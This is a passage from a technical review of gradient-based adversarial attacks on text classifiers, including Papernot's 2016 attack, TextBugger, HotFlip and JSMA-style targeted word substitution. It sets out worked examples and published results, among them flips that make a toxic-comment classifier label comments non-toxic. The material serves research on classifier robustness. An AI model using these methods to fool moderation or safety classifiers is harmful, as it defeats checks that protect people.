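That is true of probabilities, but the attack differentiates logits, which have no fixed sum. Suppose the logits are 2.0 for positive and 0.5 for negative, and a replacement lowers them to 1.0 and −1.5. The positive logit has fallen, as the attacker wanted, but the probability of "positive" has risen from 0.82 to 0.92 because the negative logit fell further.

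A two-class network's label depends on the difference between its logits, so the safe choice is to match signs with the difference between the two Jacobian columns, J(i, y) − J(i, other). J(i, y) alone gives the same signs if the two columns are negatives of each other.

The two Jacobian columns were probably close to negatives of each other. When the network trains on a review with correct label y, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights vⱼ is (pⱼ − 1[j = y]) times the averaged state. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and the first class is correct, the two factors are −0.2 and +0.2. With two classes, these factors are always equal and opposite, so each training step changes the two weight vectors by equal and opposite amounts, and v₀ + v₁ keeps its starting value. This also holds for training methods that rescale each step by the size of past gradients, because those sizes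 are the same for both classes. If the starting weights are small, v₀ ends up close to −v₁, which makes one Jacobian column close to the negative of the other.

The simplification was therefore probably harmless in this experiment, though Papernot and colleagues don't report the starting weights. It would not carry over to a classifier with many labels, where lowering the current class's logit does not determine which class the model predicts instead.

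### How later papers describe the method

Several later papers describe a different algorithm. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who picks a word at random, shifts its embedding by the fast gradient sign method, and replaces the word with the one nearest to the shifted vector in Euclidean distance. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) also describes the attack as altering a vector and mapping it to the closest word. The survey by Zhang and colleagues groups the attack with JSMA and also describes a projection onto the closest embedding.

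Papernot and colleagues' algorithm compares the dictionary words directly, without shifting a vector by a step size ε, and ignores how far away the words are. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the original word is at (0, 0) and both derivatives are positive, so the attacker wants both coordinates to fall. One candidate is at (0.05, −0.2) and another is at (−2, −3). Sign matching selects the second, more distant word because it moves both coordinates the right way. An attacker who instead shifts each coordinate by 0.1, to (−0.1, −0.1), and looks for the nearest candidate finds the first word at a distance of 0.18, even though its first coordinate moves the wrong way. The original word is closer still, at 0.14, so strict rounding would undo the change. Later attacks that shift a vector and round it have to deal with this problem.

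Replacing "I" with "Excellent" is easier to explain by sign matching than by rounding, because the two words have little in common in meaning or use and their embeddings are probably not neighbours.

The misdescriptions have also affected experiments. Because Gao and colleagues believed that the 2016 attack chose words at random, they included a "Random" baseline in their comparison. It lowered the accuracy of a word-based LSTM by an average of 6.8% of its original value, compared with 44% to 68% for their own four methods of choosing words. The baseline misspelled the words it chose, as did the other methods, and it used no derivatives or sign matching, so its weak result is not evidence about the 2016 attack.

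Ren and colleagues trace their "Gradient" baseline to the same paper. The baseline uses the first-order estimate to choose among synonyms, and it cut the accuracy of an LSTM on film reviews from 84.86% to 14.57%. Unlike the 2016 rule, it uses the sizes of the derivatives and displacements, so in the example with J = (10, 0.1, 0.1) it would select the candidate that sign matching rejects. It also considers only synonyms, whereas the 2016 attack searched the whole dictionary.

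### Results on film reviews

Papernot and colleagues trained their LSTM on a little over 2,000 reviews and tested it on 500 others. It classified every training review correctly, but only 78.21% of the test reviews. They then attacked 2,000 of the training reviews and changed the LSTM's label for every one. The reviews averaged 71.06 words, and the attack changed an average of 9.18 words per review, or about one in eight.

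The attack has no limit on the number of words it can change, so it fails only if no amount of rewriting flips the label. The average of 9.18 changed words is therefore a better measure of the network's vulnerability than the 100% figure. Papernot and colleagues don't report how that number varied, so a few reviews may have needed far more changes.

They also attacked only reviews from the network's training set. The gap of almost 22 percentage points between training and test accuracy shows that the network had partly memorised these reviews, which could distort the result in either direction. A network is usually more confident about examples it has memorised, which makes their labels harder to change, but an overfitted network can also respond erratically to small changes. In the 2015 experiments on digits, Papernot and colleagues found the same success rate, 97.05%, on training and test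 images. But that network was trained on 60,000 images, so the finding is weak evidence about a network trained on 2,000 reviews.

The classifier was weak even for its time, mislabeling more than one in five unseen reviews without any attack. The full collection has 25,000 training and 25,000 test reviews, which average 326 words by Ren and colleagues' count, so the 2016 experiment used a small sample of unusually short reviews.

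The 2016 paper shows that sign matching can find label-changing edits on this network, but it doesn't compare the attack with random replacement, so it doesn't show how much the Jacobian contributed. Random edits can do considerable damage on their own. When Ren and colleagues replaced words with randomly chosen synonyms until the label changed, the accuracy of their LSTM fell from 84.86% to 37.79%, with 17.8% of the words replaced. Random words from the whole dictionary might lower accuracy even more, since they need not resemble the originals.

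### The "Excellent" example

Papernot and colleagues print only one altered review, which now begins with "Excellent". They observe that the algorithm inserts words with highly positive connotations to mislead the network.

The attack removed the word "I", which carries almost no sentiment. The derivative at a position measures how the output would change if the embedding there changed, not how much the present word contributes to the label. A neutral word can therefore be a good place to attack. The attacker did not need to change "wouldn't", the word that makes the sentence a complaint.

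Averaging may explain why changing a single word was enough. In a ten-word review, each state makes up a tenth of the average from which the network computes the logits, and a change to the first word can affect all ten states. In a 71-word review, each state makes up only 1/71 of the average. The attack changed one word in ten in this review and about one in eight across the whole set. These proportions are similar, which would fit if the share of altered words matters more than their number, but a single published example, probably a favourable one, isn't enough to establish that.

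Step 5 ignores grammar and meaning, so an adjective can replace a pronoun if its signs fit. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge this and leave grammar to future work, along with making the changes hard for people to notice. They report a test of how people read the altered digits but none for the altered texts, so it is unknown how many of the 2,000 reviews people would still have judged the same way.

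### A network that outputs a sequence

Papernot and colleagues also attacked a small recurrent network that outputs a sequence of numbers instead of a label. There is no wrong class to aim for in this case, so the attacker chooses a desired output y* and counts the attack as successful if the actual output comes within a set margin Δ of it:

‖f(x′) − y*‖ < Δ

The training data consisted of 100 synthetic examples, each with ten steps. Each step had five input numbers and three output numbers. The researchers drew the numbers at random, then made some outputs depend strongly on the input one or two steps earlier.

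To change the output at step j, the attacker looks for input steps with large derivatives for that output and small derivatives for the others. The attacker then moves those inputs in the direction sgn(J) · sgn(y*). This pushes the output up if the desired value is positive and down if it is negative, which is only roughly right. If the output is already 3 and the attacker wants 1, for example, it pushes the output further up. The sign of the desired output minus the current output would give the correct direction.

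In the one example Papernot and colleagues show, the attacker altered one output value at step 5 and another at step 8 by making large changes to one input value at step 4 and another at step 6. The researchers had built these delays of one and two steps into the data, so the Jacobian correctly showed which inputs controlled which outputs. They give no success rate for this test. Its inputs were real numbers, so the attacker did not have to search a dictionary.

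This second attack is closer to JSMA than the attack on reviews is, because the attacker uses the sizes of the derivatives to decide which parts of the input to change. For the reviews, Papernot and colleagues specified how to choose a replacement word but not how to choose which word to replace.

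## How do derivatives show which words matter?

From 2017 onwards, researchers chose which words to replace by scoring every word and starting with the highest-scoring ones. A word has one derivative for each number in its embedding, so the attacker has to reduce perhaps 300 derivatives to a single score. Different ways of doing this can rank the words differently.

### One score from many derivatives

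Let e be a word's embedding, and let g be the derivatives of some output (a logit, a probability or the loss) with respect to e. Suppose word A has e = (0.1, 0.1) and g = (4, 3), while word B has e = (2, 1) and g = (1, 2). Five possible scores are:

| Score | How to compute it | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm | square root of the sum of g² | 5 | 2.24 |
| L1 norm | sum of the absolute values of g | 7 | 3 |
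| Largest derivative | largest absolute value in g | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | sum of g | 7 | 3 |
| Inner product | sum of g × e | 0.7 | 4 |

The Euclidean norm is the length of the derivative vector. If the embedding moves a short distance δ in the direction that changes the output most, the output changes by about δ times this norm. Moving an embedding by 0.1 could therefore change the output by about 0.5 for word A and 0.22 for word B. If instead each coordinate may move by at most δ, as in the fast gradient sign method, the largest change is about δ times the L1 norm.

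The inner product estimates the effect of setting the embedding to zero. The displacement is then −e, so to first order the output falls by an estimated 0.7 for word A and 4 for word B. Word B ranks first despite its smaller derivatives because its embedding is much further from zero. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method, usually called input times gradient, as local and first-order.

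The plain sum estimates the effect of raising every coordinate by the same amount, a change that has no special meaning for a word. Positive and negative derivatives also cancel, so a word with g = (5, −5) would score 0 even though the output is very sensitive to it.

The norm measures how much changing the word at that position could affect the classifier's output, while the inner product measures how much the current word contributes to it. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the norm as the common workaround, but adds that it leaves out the direction of the derivatives, so an attacker can't use it to predict precisely what an edit will do.

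A word can be scored by the norm of its derivative vector or by the inner product of that vector with the word's embedding. The two scores differ most in a classifier that averages the embeddings and applies a linear layer to the average. Every word then has the same derivative vector, so any norm scores all words equally, while the inner product gives each word's exact contribution to the logit.

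But the inner product relies on zero being a neutral embedding. Adding (−2, −1) to every embedding and adjusting the next layer's biases to compensate would leave all the outputs unchanged, but word B's inner product would drop from 4 to 0 and word A's from 0.7 to −10.3. The norms of the derivatives would stay the same.

### Words split into several tokens

When a model splits a word into several tokens, each token has its own derivatives, so an attacker who wants to edit whole words has to combine the tokens' scores.

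Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, average over a word's tokens. So do Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, who work on Polish and leave out punctuation. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, sum the tokens' norms, so a word with more tokens can score higher.

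Averaging a word's token norms can rank words differently from adding them. If a one-token word has a norm of 3 and each token of a three-token word has a norm of 2, averaging scores the words 3 and 2, so the first ranks higher. Adding scores them 3 and 6, so the second ranks higher. Adding fits an attack that replaces the whole word, because the first-order effects of changing its tokens add up.

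The order of averaging and taking the norm also matters. If two tokens have derivatives (3, 0) and (−3, 0), averaging the vectors first gives 0, but averaging their norms gives 3. Yoo and colleagues don't specify which order they used.

### Three early attacks

In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2017), Liang, Li and colleagues attacked a network that processed encyclopedia entries character by character and sorted them into 14 classes, such as company, building and film. They computed the gradient of the loss and marked the 50 characters with the largest derivatives as "hot". A word with at least three hot characters became a hot word, and adjacent hot words formed a hot phrase. For a network that processed whole words, they looked directly for the word vectors with the largest derivatives.

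Liang and colleagues used the hot phrases in a text to decide where to edit it. To find phrases to insert, they collected hot phrases from all the training texts and counted the most frequent ones in each class. For buildings, the most frequent was "historic", with 7,279 occurrences, ahead of "building" and "church". Inserting "historic" into an entry on Uganda's stock exchange changed the label from company, with 99.7% confidence, to building, with 88.6%. The top ten for buildings also included "is a" and "is", so words can have large derivatives even if a reader would not associate them with the class.

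One reason may be how the network encoded characters. It represented each character as a one-hot vector, with a derivative for every character in the alphabet. The largest derivative may belong to a letter other than the one in that position, so a character can be hot because replacing it with that letter would change the loss, even if the present letter contributes little.

Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, began with a definition based on removing the word. If removing word w from text s leaves the label y unchanged, the word's contribution is the fall in that label's probability:

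C(w) = p(y | s) − p(y | s without w)

If the label changes to y′, they add the two labels' probabilities instead:

C(w) = p(y | s) + p(y′ | s without w)

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.8 probability of being positive. Removing one word lowers this to 0.6, so that word scores 0.2. Removing another word makes the classifier label the review negative with probability 0.55, so that word scores 1.35. With two classes, a word whose removal changes the label scores at least 1, and any other word scores at most 0.5.

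Computing this for every word takes a long time on long texts, so Samanta and Mehta approximate it with the gradient of the loss:

C(w) = −∂L/∂w

This formula treats the word as a single number. If the word is an embedding e, the right-hand side is a vector, and there is no obvious way to sort vectors. The formula makes sense if the network receives word counts, which is how Samanta and Mehta describe their features. Removing a word that occurs once lowers its count by 1, and −∂L/∂w is the first-order estimate of the resulting rise in the loss. For an embedding, the equivalent estimate is minus the inner product of e and the loss gradient.

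The same gap is harder to explain away in TextBugger, an attack that Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, based explicitly on the Jacobian. They define the importance of word xᵢ as

C(xᵢ) = ∂F_y/∂xᵢ

where F_y is the probability of the current label. Their experiments used embeddings of 300 numbers, so each C is a vector of 300 derivatives, but they give no norm or product for turning it into one number. A programmer reproducing the attack would have to guess, and the guess would decide whether word A or word B came first.

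Li and colleagues use the gradient of the probability, while the two 2017 attacks use the gradient of the loss. Ranking words by gradient norm gives the same order either way, because the two gradients differ only by a factor that is the same for every word in the text.

### TextBugger's algorithm and results

With white-box access, TextBugger works as follows:

1. Compute C for every word in the original text and sort the words from highest to lowest.
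2. Take the next word on the list and make five kinds of edit: insert a space, delete a letter, swap two adjacent letters, replace a letter with a lookalike or a neighbour on the keyboard, or replace the word with one of its five nearest neighbours in an embedding space.
3. Run the classifier on each edited text and keep the edit that lowers the correct label's probability the most.
4. Give up if the text is no longer similar enough to the original. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise return to step 2.

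The misspellings work because the classifier has a fixed dictionary. It has an embedding for "foolish" but probably not for "fo0lish", which a reader still understands, so the classifier replaces the misspelling with the vector for unknown words.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on IMDB film reviews, which average 216 words by their count, and MR film review snippets, which average 32. They compared it with random word choice and with two image attacks that shift the embeddings and then substitute the nearest words. The table gives success rates, with the share of words changed in parentheses.

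| Model | Reviews | TextBugger | DeepFool + nearest word | FGSM + nearest word | Random | Accuracy before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MR | 92.7% (6.1%) | 35.2% (4.9%) | 32.4% (4.3%) | 2.1% (10%) | 73.7% |
| Logistic regression | IMDB | 95.2% (4.9%) | 30.0% (5.8%) | 41.1% (8.7%) | 2.7% (10%) | 82.1% |
| Convolutional network | MR | 85.1% (9.8%) | 28.5% (5.4%) | 25.7% (7.5%) | 1.5% (10%) | 78.1% |
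| Convolutional network | IMDB | 90.5% (4.2%) | 23.9% (2.7%) | 36.2% (10.6%) | 1.3% (10%) | 89.4% |
| LSTM | MR | 80.2% (10.2%) | 24.4% (11.3%) | 25.0% (6.6%) | 1.8% (10%) | 80.1% |
| LSTM | IMDB | 86.7% (6.9%) | 26.3% (3.6%) | 31.5% (9.0%) | 0.8% (10%) | 90.7% |

TextBugger succeeded on 80.2% to 95.2% of texts, while choosing words at random succeeded on 0.8% to 2.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to choose important words to succeed.

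The experiment doesn't establish this, because TextBugger had other advantages over the random baseline. It tried several edits for each word, kept the most damaging one, and continued until the label changed. The baseline modified a fixed 10% of the words, and Li and colleagues don't describe how it modified them. To isolate the effect of the ranking, they would have had to run TextBugger on the words in random order.

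The ranking may have contributed nothing to the attack on logistic regression. This is a linear classifier, so if its input was the average of the word embeddings, every word had the same derivative vector. Ranking words by the norm of that vector would then have given them all the same score, yet TextBugger succeeded most often against this model.

### Gradients compared with deletion

An attacker can also measure a word's importance directly by deleting it, or replacing it with the unknown-word token, and recording how far the correct label's probability falls. This requires no derivatives, and TextBugger ranks words by deletion in the black-box setting.

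Yoo and colleagues ran the kind of controlled comparison that TextBugger lacked. Their attack goes down the ranked list and gives each word the permitted replacement that most reduces the correct label's probability. They kept everything else the same and varied only the ranking. They attacked an LSTM and BERT, a widely used transformer, on reviews from Yelp and MR, and also attacked BERT on SNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. The replacements came from HowNet, WordNet or a set of word embeddings, which made 15 settings in all. The average success rates were:

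| Ranking | HowNet (5 settings) | WordNet and embeddings (10 settings) | All 15 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 81.4% | 46.1% | 57.9% |
| Deletion | 81.1% | 45.7% | 57.5% |
| Gradient norm | 73.8% | 45.9% | 55.2% |
| Random order | 72.0% | 44.8% | 53.8% |

The gradient norm beat random order by only 1.4 percentage points on average. Against BERT on SNLI with HowNet, it did much worse than random order, at 68.4% compared with 82.6%. It beat both masking and deletion in three settings, all on MR. Yoo and colleagues didn't test the inner product, so the results don't show whether a different score from the same derivatives would have done better.

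The ranking mattered most with HowNet, which gave the attacker the most choice. This is probably because the whole text may differ only so much from the original, and with a poor ranking the attacker can use up that allowance on words that barely affect the label.

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) found in *Don't Search for a Search Method* that ranking words helps an attack little under the strictest limits on replacements. The rule for embedding-based replacements permitted an average of only 0.72 neighbours per word. Attacks on BERT with MR reviews succeeded 17.8% of the time when words were ranked by masking, 17.0% when they were ranked by deletion and 16.8% in random order. Without the limits, all three methods succeeded on more than 99% of reviews, but random order changed 20.2% of the words, compared with 16.6% for masking and 16.4% for deletion. A good ranking can therefore reduce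 the number of edits even when it has no effect on the success rate.

The main advantage of gradients is speed. To rank the words in a 200-word review by deletion, the attacker has to run the classifier about 200 times, and *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) points out that these runs always come before the first edit. A gradient ranking takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, whatever the length of the text. In Yoo and colleagues' tests on Yelp with embedding-based replacements, successful attacks on BERT needed an average of 55 queries with gradients and 187 with masking.

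In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) replaced the deletion-based word ranking in the TextFooler attack with a ranking by the L1 norm of the loss gradient. This cut the time to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews from 17,268 seconds to 8,760.

An earlier comparison also favoured deletion. In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) ranked words by deletion or by the L1 norm of the gradient, then masked the top words. They rate the deletion ranking's success as high and the gradient ranking's as medium. But masking a word is almost the same edit as deleting it, so the test favours the deletion ranking. Researchers who explain image classifiers report a similar trade-off. According to *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), gradient methods are fast but often reflect the model's behaviour poorly, while methods that cover up parts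 of the input are generally slower and more accurate.

### Important words with small derivatives

A derivative describes the effect of a small change, but removing or replacing a word is a large one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives this mismatch as its main objection to gradient scores.

The tanh function from the recurrent network shows how the ranking can go wrong. Suppose two words each have a single number as their embedding, and the output is

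f = tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂)

with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0.2. The first word contributes 0.995 to the output and the second 0.197. But tanh is almost flat at 3, so the first word's derivative is only 0.0099, while the second word's is 0.961. A norm therefore ranks the second word far ahead. The inner product does too, with 0.192 against 0.030, because it extends the flat slope all the way to zero. Deletion gives the right order.

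With two classes, the softmax of a very confident classifier shrinks every word's derivatives by the same factor, so it doesn't change the words' ranking in this way.

Deletion fails when words duplicate each other. Suppose a review contains both "terrible" and "awful", and the output is tanh(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ represent the two words and both equal 3. Removing either word lowers the output by only 0.005, because the other keeps it near 1. Removing both lowers it to 0. The derivatives are also tiny, so both methods would rank these words low.

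One remedy is to average the gradient at many points between a neutral baseline, such as all zeros, and the input. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* describes a method of this kind as less sensitive to the gradient at the input. In the first example, the average slope between 0 and 3 is 0.332, and multiplying it by 3 recovers the first word's full contribution of 0.995. In the second, averaging along the path gives each word half of the total, 0.5. Each point requires an extra forward and backward pass.

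SHAP, which needs no derivatives, averages a word's effect over many combinations of present and absent words. It would also give "terrible" and "awful" 0.5 each. Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared SHAP with several gradient methods, including gradient times input and averaged gradients, for choosing which words to change in Polish texts. SHAP gave the highest success rate against the classifiers they used to compute the scores. They made typos and other fixed kinds of edits without testing alternatives on the model, so their comparison is better evidence about ranking than TextBugger's.

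### Gradients and attention

Another way to rank words is by attention weights, which determine how strongly each position in a transformer draws on the others. Two recent studies differ on whether gradients rank words better.

Tuck and Verma tested ways to rank words as part of a method for detecting adversarial texts. They checked how high each ranking placed the words that an attack had altered. Gradient norms did better than attention, a mixture of the two, or random choice. In Yelp reviews with one to six altered words, classified by RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the 20 words with the highest gradient scores included more than 80% of the altered words. With attention, the share fell below 40% in the most heavily altered reviews.

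Their other main measurement provides little evidence about ranking. They masked the chosen words one at a time and measured how far the model's internal representation of the text moved. It moved 1.93 times as far in adversarial texts as in ordinary ones when they chose words by gradient, and 1.88 times as far when they chose at random. Adversarial texts were therefore unstable almost regardless of which words were masked.

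Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, used seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters as classifiers. They kept the top 20% of tokens in a ranking, deleted the rest, and checked whether this preserved the prediction better than 50 random selections of the same size. On short film-review sentences, the gradient selection beat fewer than half of the random ones in five of the seven models, and ranking tokens by attention worked better than ranking them by gradients in all seven. The poor gradient rankings typically ranked function words from the start of the sentence highest, placing "a" above "gorgeous".

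Gradients did better on longer IMDB reviews, where they beat 91.4% of random selections in one model. The test is also imperfect because deleting 80% of a text leaves input unlike what the model normally receives. When Basu and Chakraborty filled the gaps with words from other texts, one attention result fell from 86.4% to 42.6%.

Tuck and Verma looked for words that an attacker had already changed, while Basu and Chakraborty looked for words that support the label in ordinary text. Neither study tested which words an attacker should change next. A large derivative at "a" may help an attacker who can put any word there, as in the 2016 attack, but it doesn't help one who can only use synonyms, because "a" has none.

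A ranking can take this into account by including the effect of the available replacements. Yoo and colleagues tested one that Ren and colleagues introduced in 2019. It multiplies the effect of masking a word by the effect of its best permitted replacement. Its average success rate over the 15 settings was 61.4%, compared with 57.9% for masking alone, but it needed more queries. Against BERT on Yelp with HowNet, the number of queries rose from 344 to 1,300.

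## How does the target class determine the replacement word?

An attacker uses a ranking to decide where to edit a text and the derivatives of the class scores to choose the replacement word. To get the label "positive", the attacker needs a word whose embedding differs from the original word's in a direction that raises the positive logit relative to the others. The 2016 attack on film reviews compared only the signs of the coordinates of the displacement between the two embeddings with those of the derivative. Later attacks generally use the first-order estimate, the derivative times the displacement.

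### Signs and sizes

Suppose that embeddings have two numbers, that a classifier labels a review negative, and that the attacker wants to replace "dull", which lies at (1, 1). The derivative of the negative logit there is (−3, −0.2). Raising either coordinate lowers the logit, but the first coordinate matters 15 times as much. The dictionary offers three candidates:

| Candidate | Embedding | Displacement | Coordinates moving the right way | Estimated change in the negative logit |
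|---|---|---|---|---|
| drab | (1.1, 1.1) | (0.1, 0.1) | 2 | −0.30 − 0.02 = −0.32 |
| superb | (3, 0.9) | (2, −0.1) | 1 | −6.00 + 0.02 = −5.98 |
| slow | (0.8, 1.3) | (−0.2, 0.3) | 1 | 0.60 − 0.06 = +0.54 |

Sign agreement selects "drab", which is so close to "dull" that the swap has almost no effect. The first-order estimate selects "superb", whose expected effect is almost 19 times as large. Sign agreement also gives "superb" and "slow" the same score, although "slow" would strengthen the negative label.

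The estimate grows in proportion to the displacement, so distant words tend to score higher. A word at (2, 2) would match "drab" in every sign but have ten times its estimated effect. Choosing distant words helps only if the estimate holds over long distances. It also makes the attacker more likely to pick words that change the meaning, as "superb" does here.

### HotFlip's rule

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) derived the estimate without embeddings. They attacked classifiers that read text character by character. Their basic edit, a flip, replaces one character with another.

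Each character enters the network as a one-hot vector x. Flipping character a to character b lowers entry a from 1 to 0 and raises entry b from 0 to 1. The change is therefore a vector v with −1 at position a, +1 at position b and 0 everywhere else. To first order, the loss changes by

ΔL ≈ ∇ₓL · v = ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

The attacker computes this difference for every position and every possible new character, then makes the flip with the largest value. Entry b is 0 in the actual text, but the loss still has a derivative with respect to it. That derivative is the rate at which the loss would change if the attacker could mix in a little of character b.

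This difference is the loss gradient times the displacement. The embedding is e = Ex, so raising x_b by a small amount adds that amount of column E_b to the embedding. Let g = ∂L/∂e. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂x_b = g · E_b and ∂L/∂x_a = g · E_a

and therefore

ΔL ≈ g · E_b − g · E_a = g · (E_b − E_a) = g · d

where d is the displacement. The "dull" example gives the same answer both ways, with the negative logit in place of the loss. The one-hot derivative is −3 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = −3.2 for "dull" and −3 × 3 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −9.18 for "superb". The difference is −5.98, as before.

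One forward pass and one backward pass give g at every position. Multiplying each g by the embedding matrix scores every possible flip in the text. The attacker doesn't need to rank positions first, because the search compares all pairs of position and replacement at once. The rule works equally well for words or tokens, but Ebrahimi and colleagues had to add strict limits on word flips to preserve the meaning.

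At a single position, g · E_a is the same for every candidate, so an attacker can leave it out. *CamoDocs* (2026), which describes an attack on language models that retrieve documents, ranks candidate tokens by g · E_b alone. Leaving out g · E_a is a mistake when comparing positions, because it can differ between them. Suppose g · E_a is 5 at one position and 0 at another, and the best values of g · E_b are 6 and 4. The estimates, g · E_b − g · E_a, are then 1 and 4, so the second position is better even though the first has the larger g · E_b. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a search over all positions that keeps the subtraction.

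Ebrahimi and colleagues also allow insertions and deletions, which they treat as several flips because the letters after the edit change position. Deleting the first letter of "ships" takes five flips: s to h, h to i, i to p, p to s, and the final s to a blank. They add up the estimates for the N flips and divide the total by √(2N), the length of the vector that represents the edit.

The division favours single flips. A deletion that takes five flips and should raise the loss by 3 scores 3/√10 = 0.95. A single flip that should raise the loss by only 1.5 scores higher, at 1.5/√2 = 1.06. This may be one reason why about 80% of the edits in the experiments were flips.

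### Beam search

One flip is often not enough to fool the classifier. A greedy search makes the best flip, recomputes the derivatives and repeats. HotFlip uses a beam search, which extends each of the b best partly edited texts by one edit at each step and keeps the best b results. The search can therefore keep an edit that looks second-best at first but combines well with later ones.

The score of a sequence of edits is the sum of their estimated effects. For three edits it is

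score(c₁, c₂, c₃) = ∂L(x₀)/∂c₁ + ∂L(x₁)/∂c₂ + ∂L(x₂)/∂c₃

where x₀ is the original text, x₁ is the text after the first edit and x₂ is the text after the second. The derivatives are therefore up to date at every step, unlike those in the 2016 algorithm as printed. But the sum still includes any errors in the earlier estimates. The attacker could remove most of these errors for free, because the forward pass needed for each new set of derivatives also gives the true loss of the edited text.

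A HotFlip search with r edits and a beam width of b takes about b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every possible flip on the model would take about b × r × L × |V| forward passes, where L is the length of the text and |V| is the size of the alphabet. For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 96, a beam width of 10 and 20 edits, HotFlip takes about 200 passes in each direction, while testing every flip would take about 3.84 million forward passes.

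In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) measured how beam size affects the number of flips HotFlip needs to make a toxic-comment classifier label a comment non-toxic. The average was 13.8 flips with a beam of 1 (a greedy search), 4.6 with a beam of 5, and 4.5 with a beam of 10. Random flips took an average of 56.

Almost all of the improvement came from the difficult comments, the 15% or so that consisted mostly of repeated profanities. On the other 85%, the greedy search needed 2.24 flips and the beam of 5 needed 2.18. The averages imply that the difficult comments took roughly 79 flips with the greedy search and 18 with the beam of 5. A beam therefore helps mainly when an attack needs many edits.

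### Results on news articles

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG News, which contains short news texts in four classes: World, Sports, Business, and Science and Technology. Their classifier built a vector for each word from its characters, then passed these vectors to an LSTM. It mislabelled 8.27% of unaltered test articles. The attack used a beam of 10 and could change up to 10% of an article's characters. It could only turn a word into a string outside the vocabulary, which prevents many changes of meaning, such as "food" to "good".

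The attack succeeded on more than 90% of articles even when only wrong labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 counted. At a confidence of 0.5, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about eight in a 200-character text. Greedy search did worse, especially at high confidence, and random character changes made without using derivatives did worse than HotFlip. HotFlip succeeded on 98.16% of articles in a separate test that used only flips and had no confidence requirement.

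In one example, replacing "mood" with "mooP" in an article about the South African township of Soweto changed the label from World (57% confidence) to Science and Technology (95% confidence). In another, replacing "opposition" with "oBposition" changed the label of an article about British politics from World to Business.

The edits affected people much less than the classifier. Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to classify 600 articles, half of them altered. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered articles, all of which the classifier got wrong.

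The classifier's word vectors help explain its weakness. After "local" became "loral", the nearest words to the altered vector were "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among them. Unlike a dictionary-based classifier, this network computes a vector for any string, so changing one character can move the vector far towards a word with a different meaning.

### Three or more classes

HotFlip raises the loss for the correct label, and any wrong label counts as success. An attacker who wants a particular label must also consider how a replacement affects the other classes. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) found in *Single Word Change is All You Need* that inserting the word "online" repeatedly made a classifier label business news as technology news. The same word would hardly help an attacker who wanted the label "sport".

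The JSMA score extends naturally to words if estimated changes take the place of single derivatives. For a displacement d at position i and a target class t, let

A = J(i, t) · d

B = Σ_{j≠t} J(i, j) · d

The score is A · |B| if A is positive and B is negative, and 0 otherwise. Words need only one map because the displacement already includes the direction, while images need separate maps for brightening and darkening.

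Suppose that the classifier in the "dull" example has a third class, neutral, and that the attacker wants the label "positive". The derivative of the positive logit is (1, 0.5) and that of the neutral logit is (1.5, 0). Replacing "dull" with "superb" should then have these effects:

- Positive: 1 × 2 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = +1.95
- Neutral: 1.5 × 2 + 0 × (−0.1) = +3.00
- Negative: −5.98, as before

So A = 1.95 and B = 3.00 − 5.98 = −2.98. "Superb" passes both conditions, with a score of 1.95 × 2.98 = 5.81. "Drab" scores only 0.15 × 0.17 = 0.03, and "slow" fails.

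But the neutral logit rises by 3.00 and the positive logit by only 1.95. If the logits start at 3 for negative and 1 for each of the others, the classifier will label the edited review neutral. The sum B doesn't reflect this because the large fall in the negative logit outweighs the rise in the neutral one. Once the negative logit is below the positive one, lowering it further still improves the score but doesn't help the attacker.

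The score also grows with the square of the displacement, since A and B both grow in proportion to it, so JSMA's formula favours distant words more strongly than the first-order estimate does.

Papernot and colleagues noted in 2015 that attackers could build other saliency maps from the same derivatives. One that avoids the hidden rival is the target's margin over the strongest other class after the swap:

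M = (z_t + Δ_t) − max_{j≠t} (z_j + Δ_j)

Here z is a logit before the swap and Δ is its estimated change. If the estimates are accurate, the classifier gives the target label exactly when M is positive. Suppose that the dictionary also contains "charming" at (2, 2.5), a displacement of (1, 1.5) from "dull":

| Word | Negative logit | Neutral logit | Positive logit | JSMA score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
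| dull | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | n/a | −2.00 |
| superb | −2.98 | 4.00 | 2.95 | 5.81 | −1.05 |
| charming | −0.30 | 2.50 | 2.75 | 3.15 | +0.25 |

JSMA's score favours "superb", while the margin favours "charming", the only candidate that should produce the label "positive".

The attacker has to find the strongest rival class again for each candidate word, because a swap can change which class that is. Before the swap, the strongest rival is negative, and "superb" increases the positive logit's lead over negative by 7.93, compared with 5.05 for "charming". An attacker who looked only at that lead would wrongly choose "superb".

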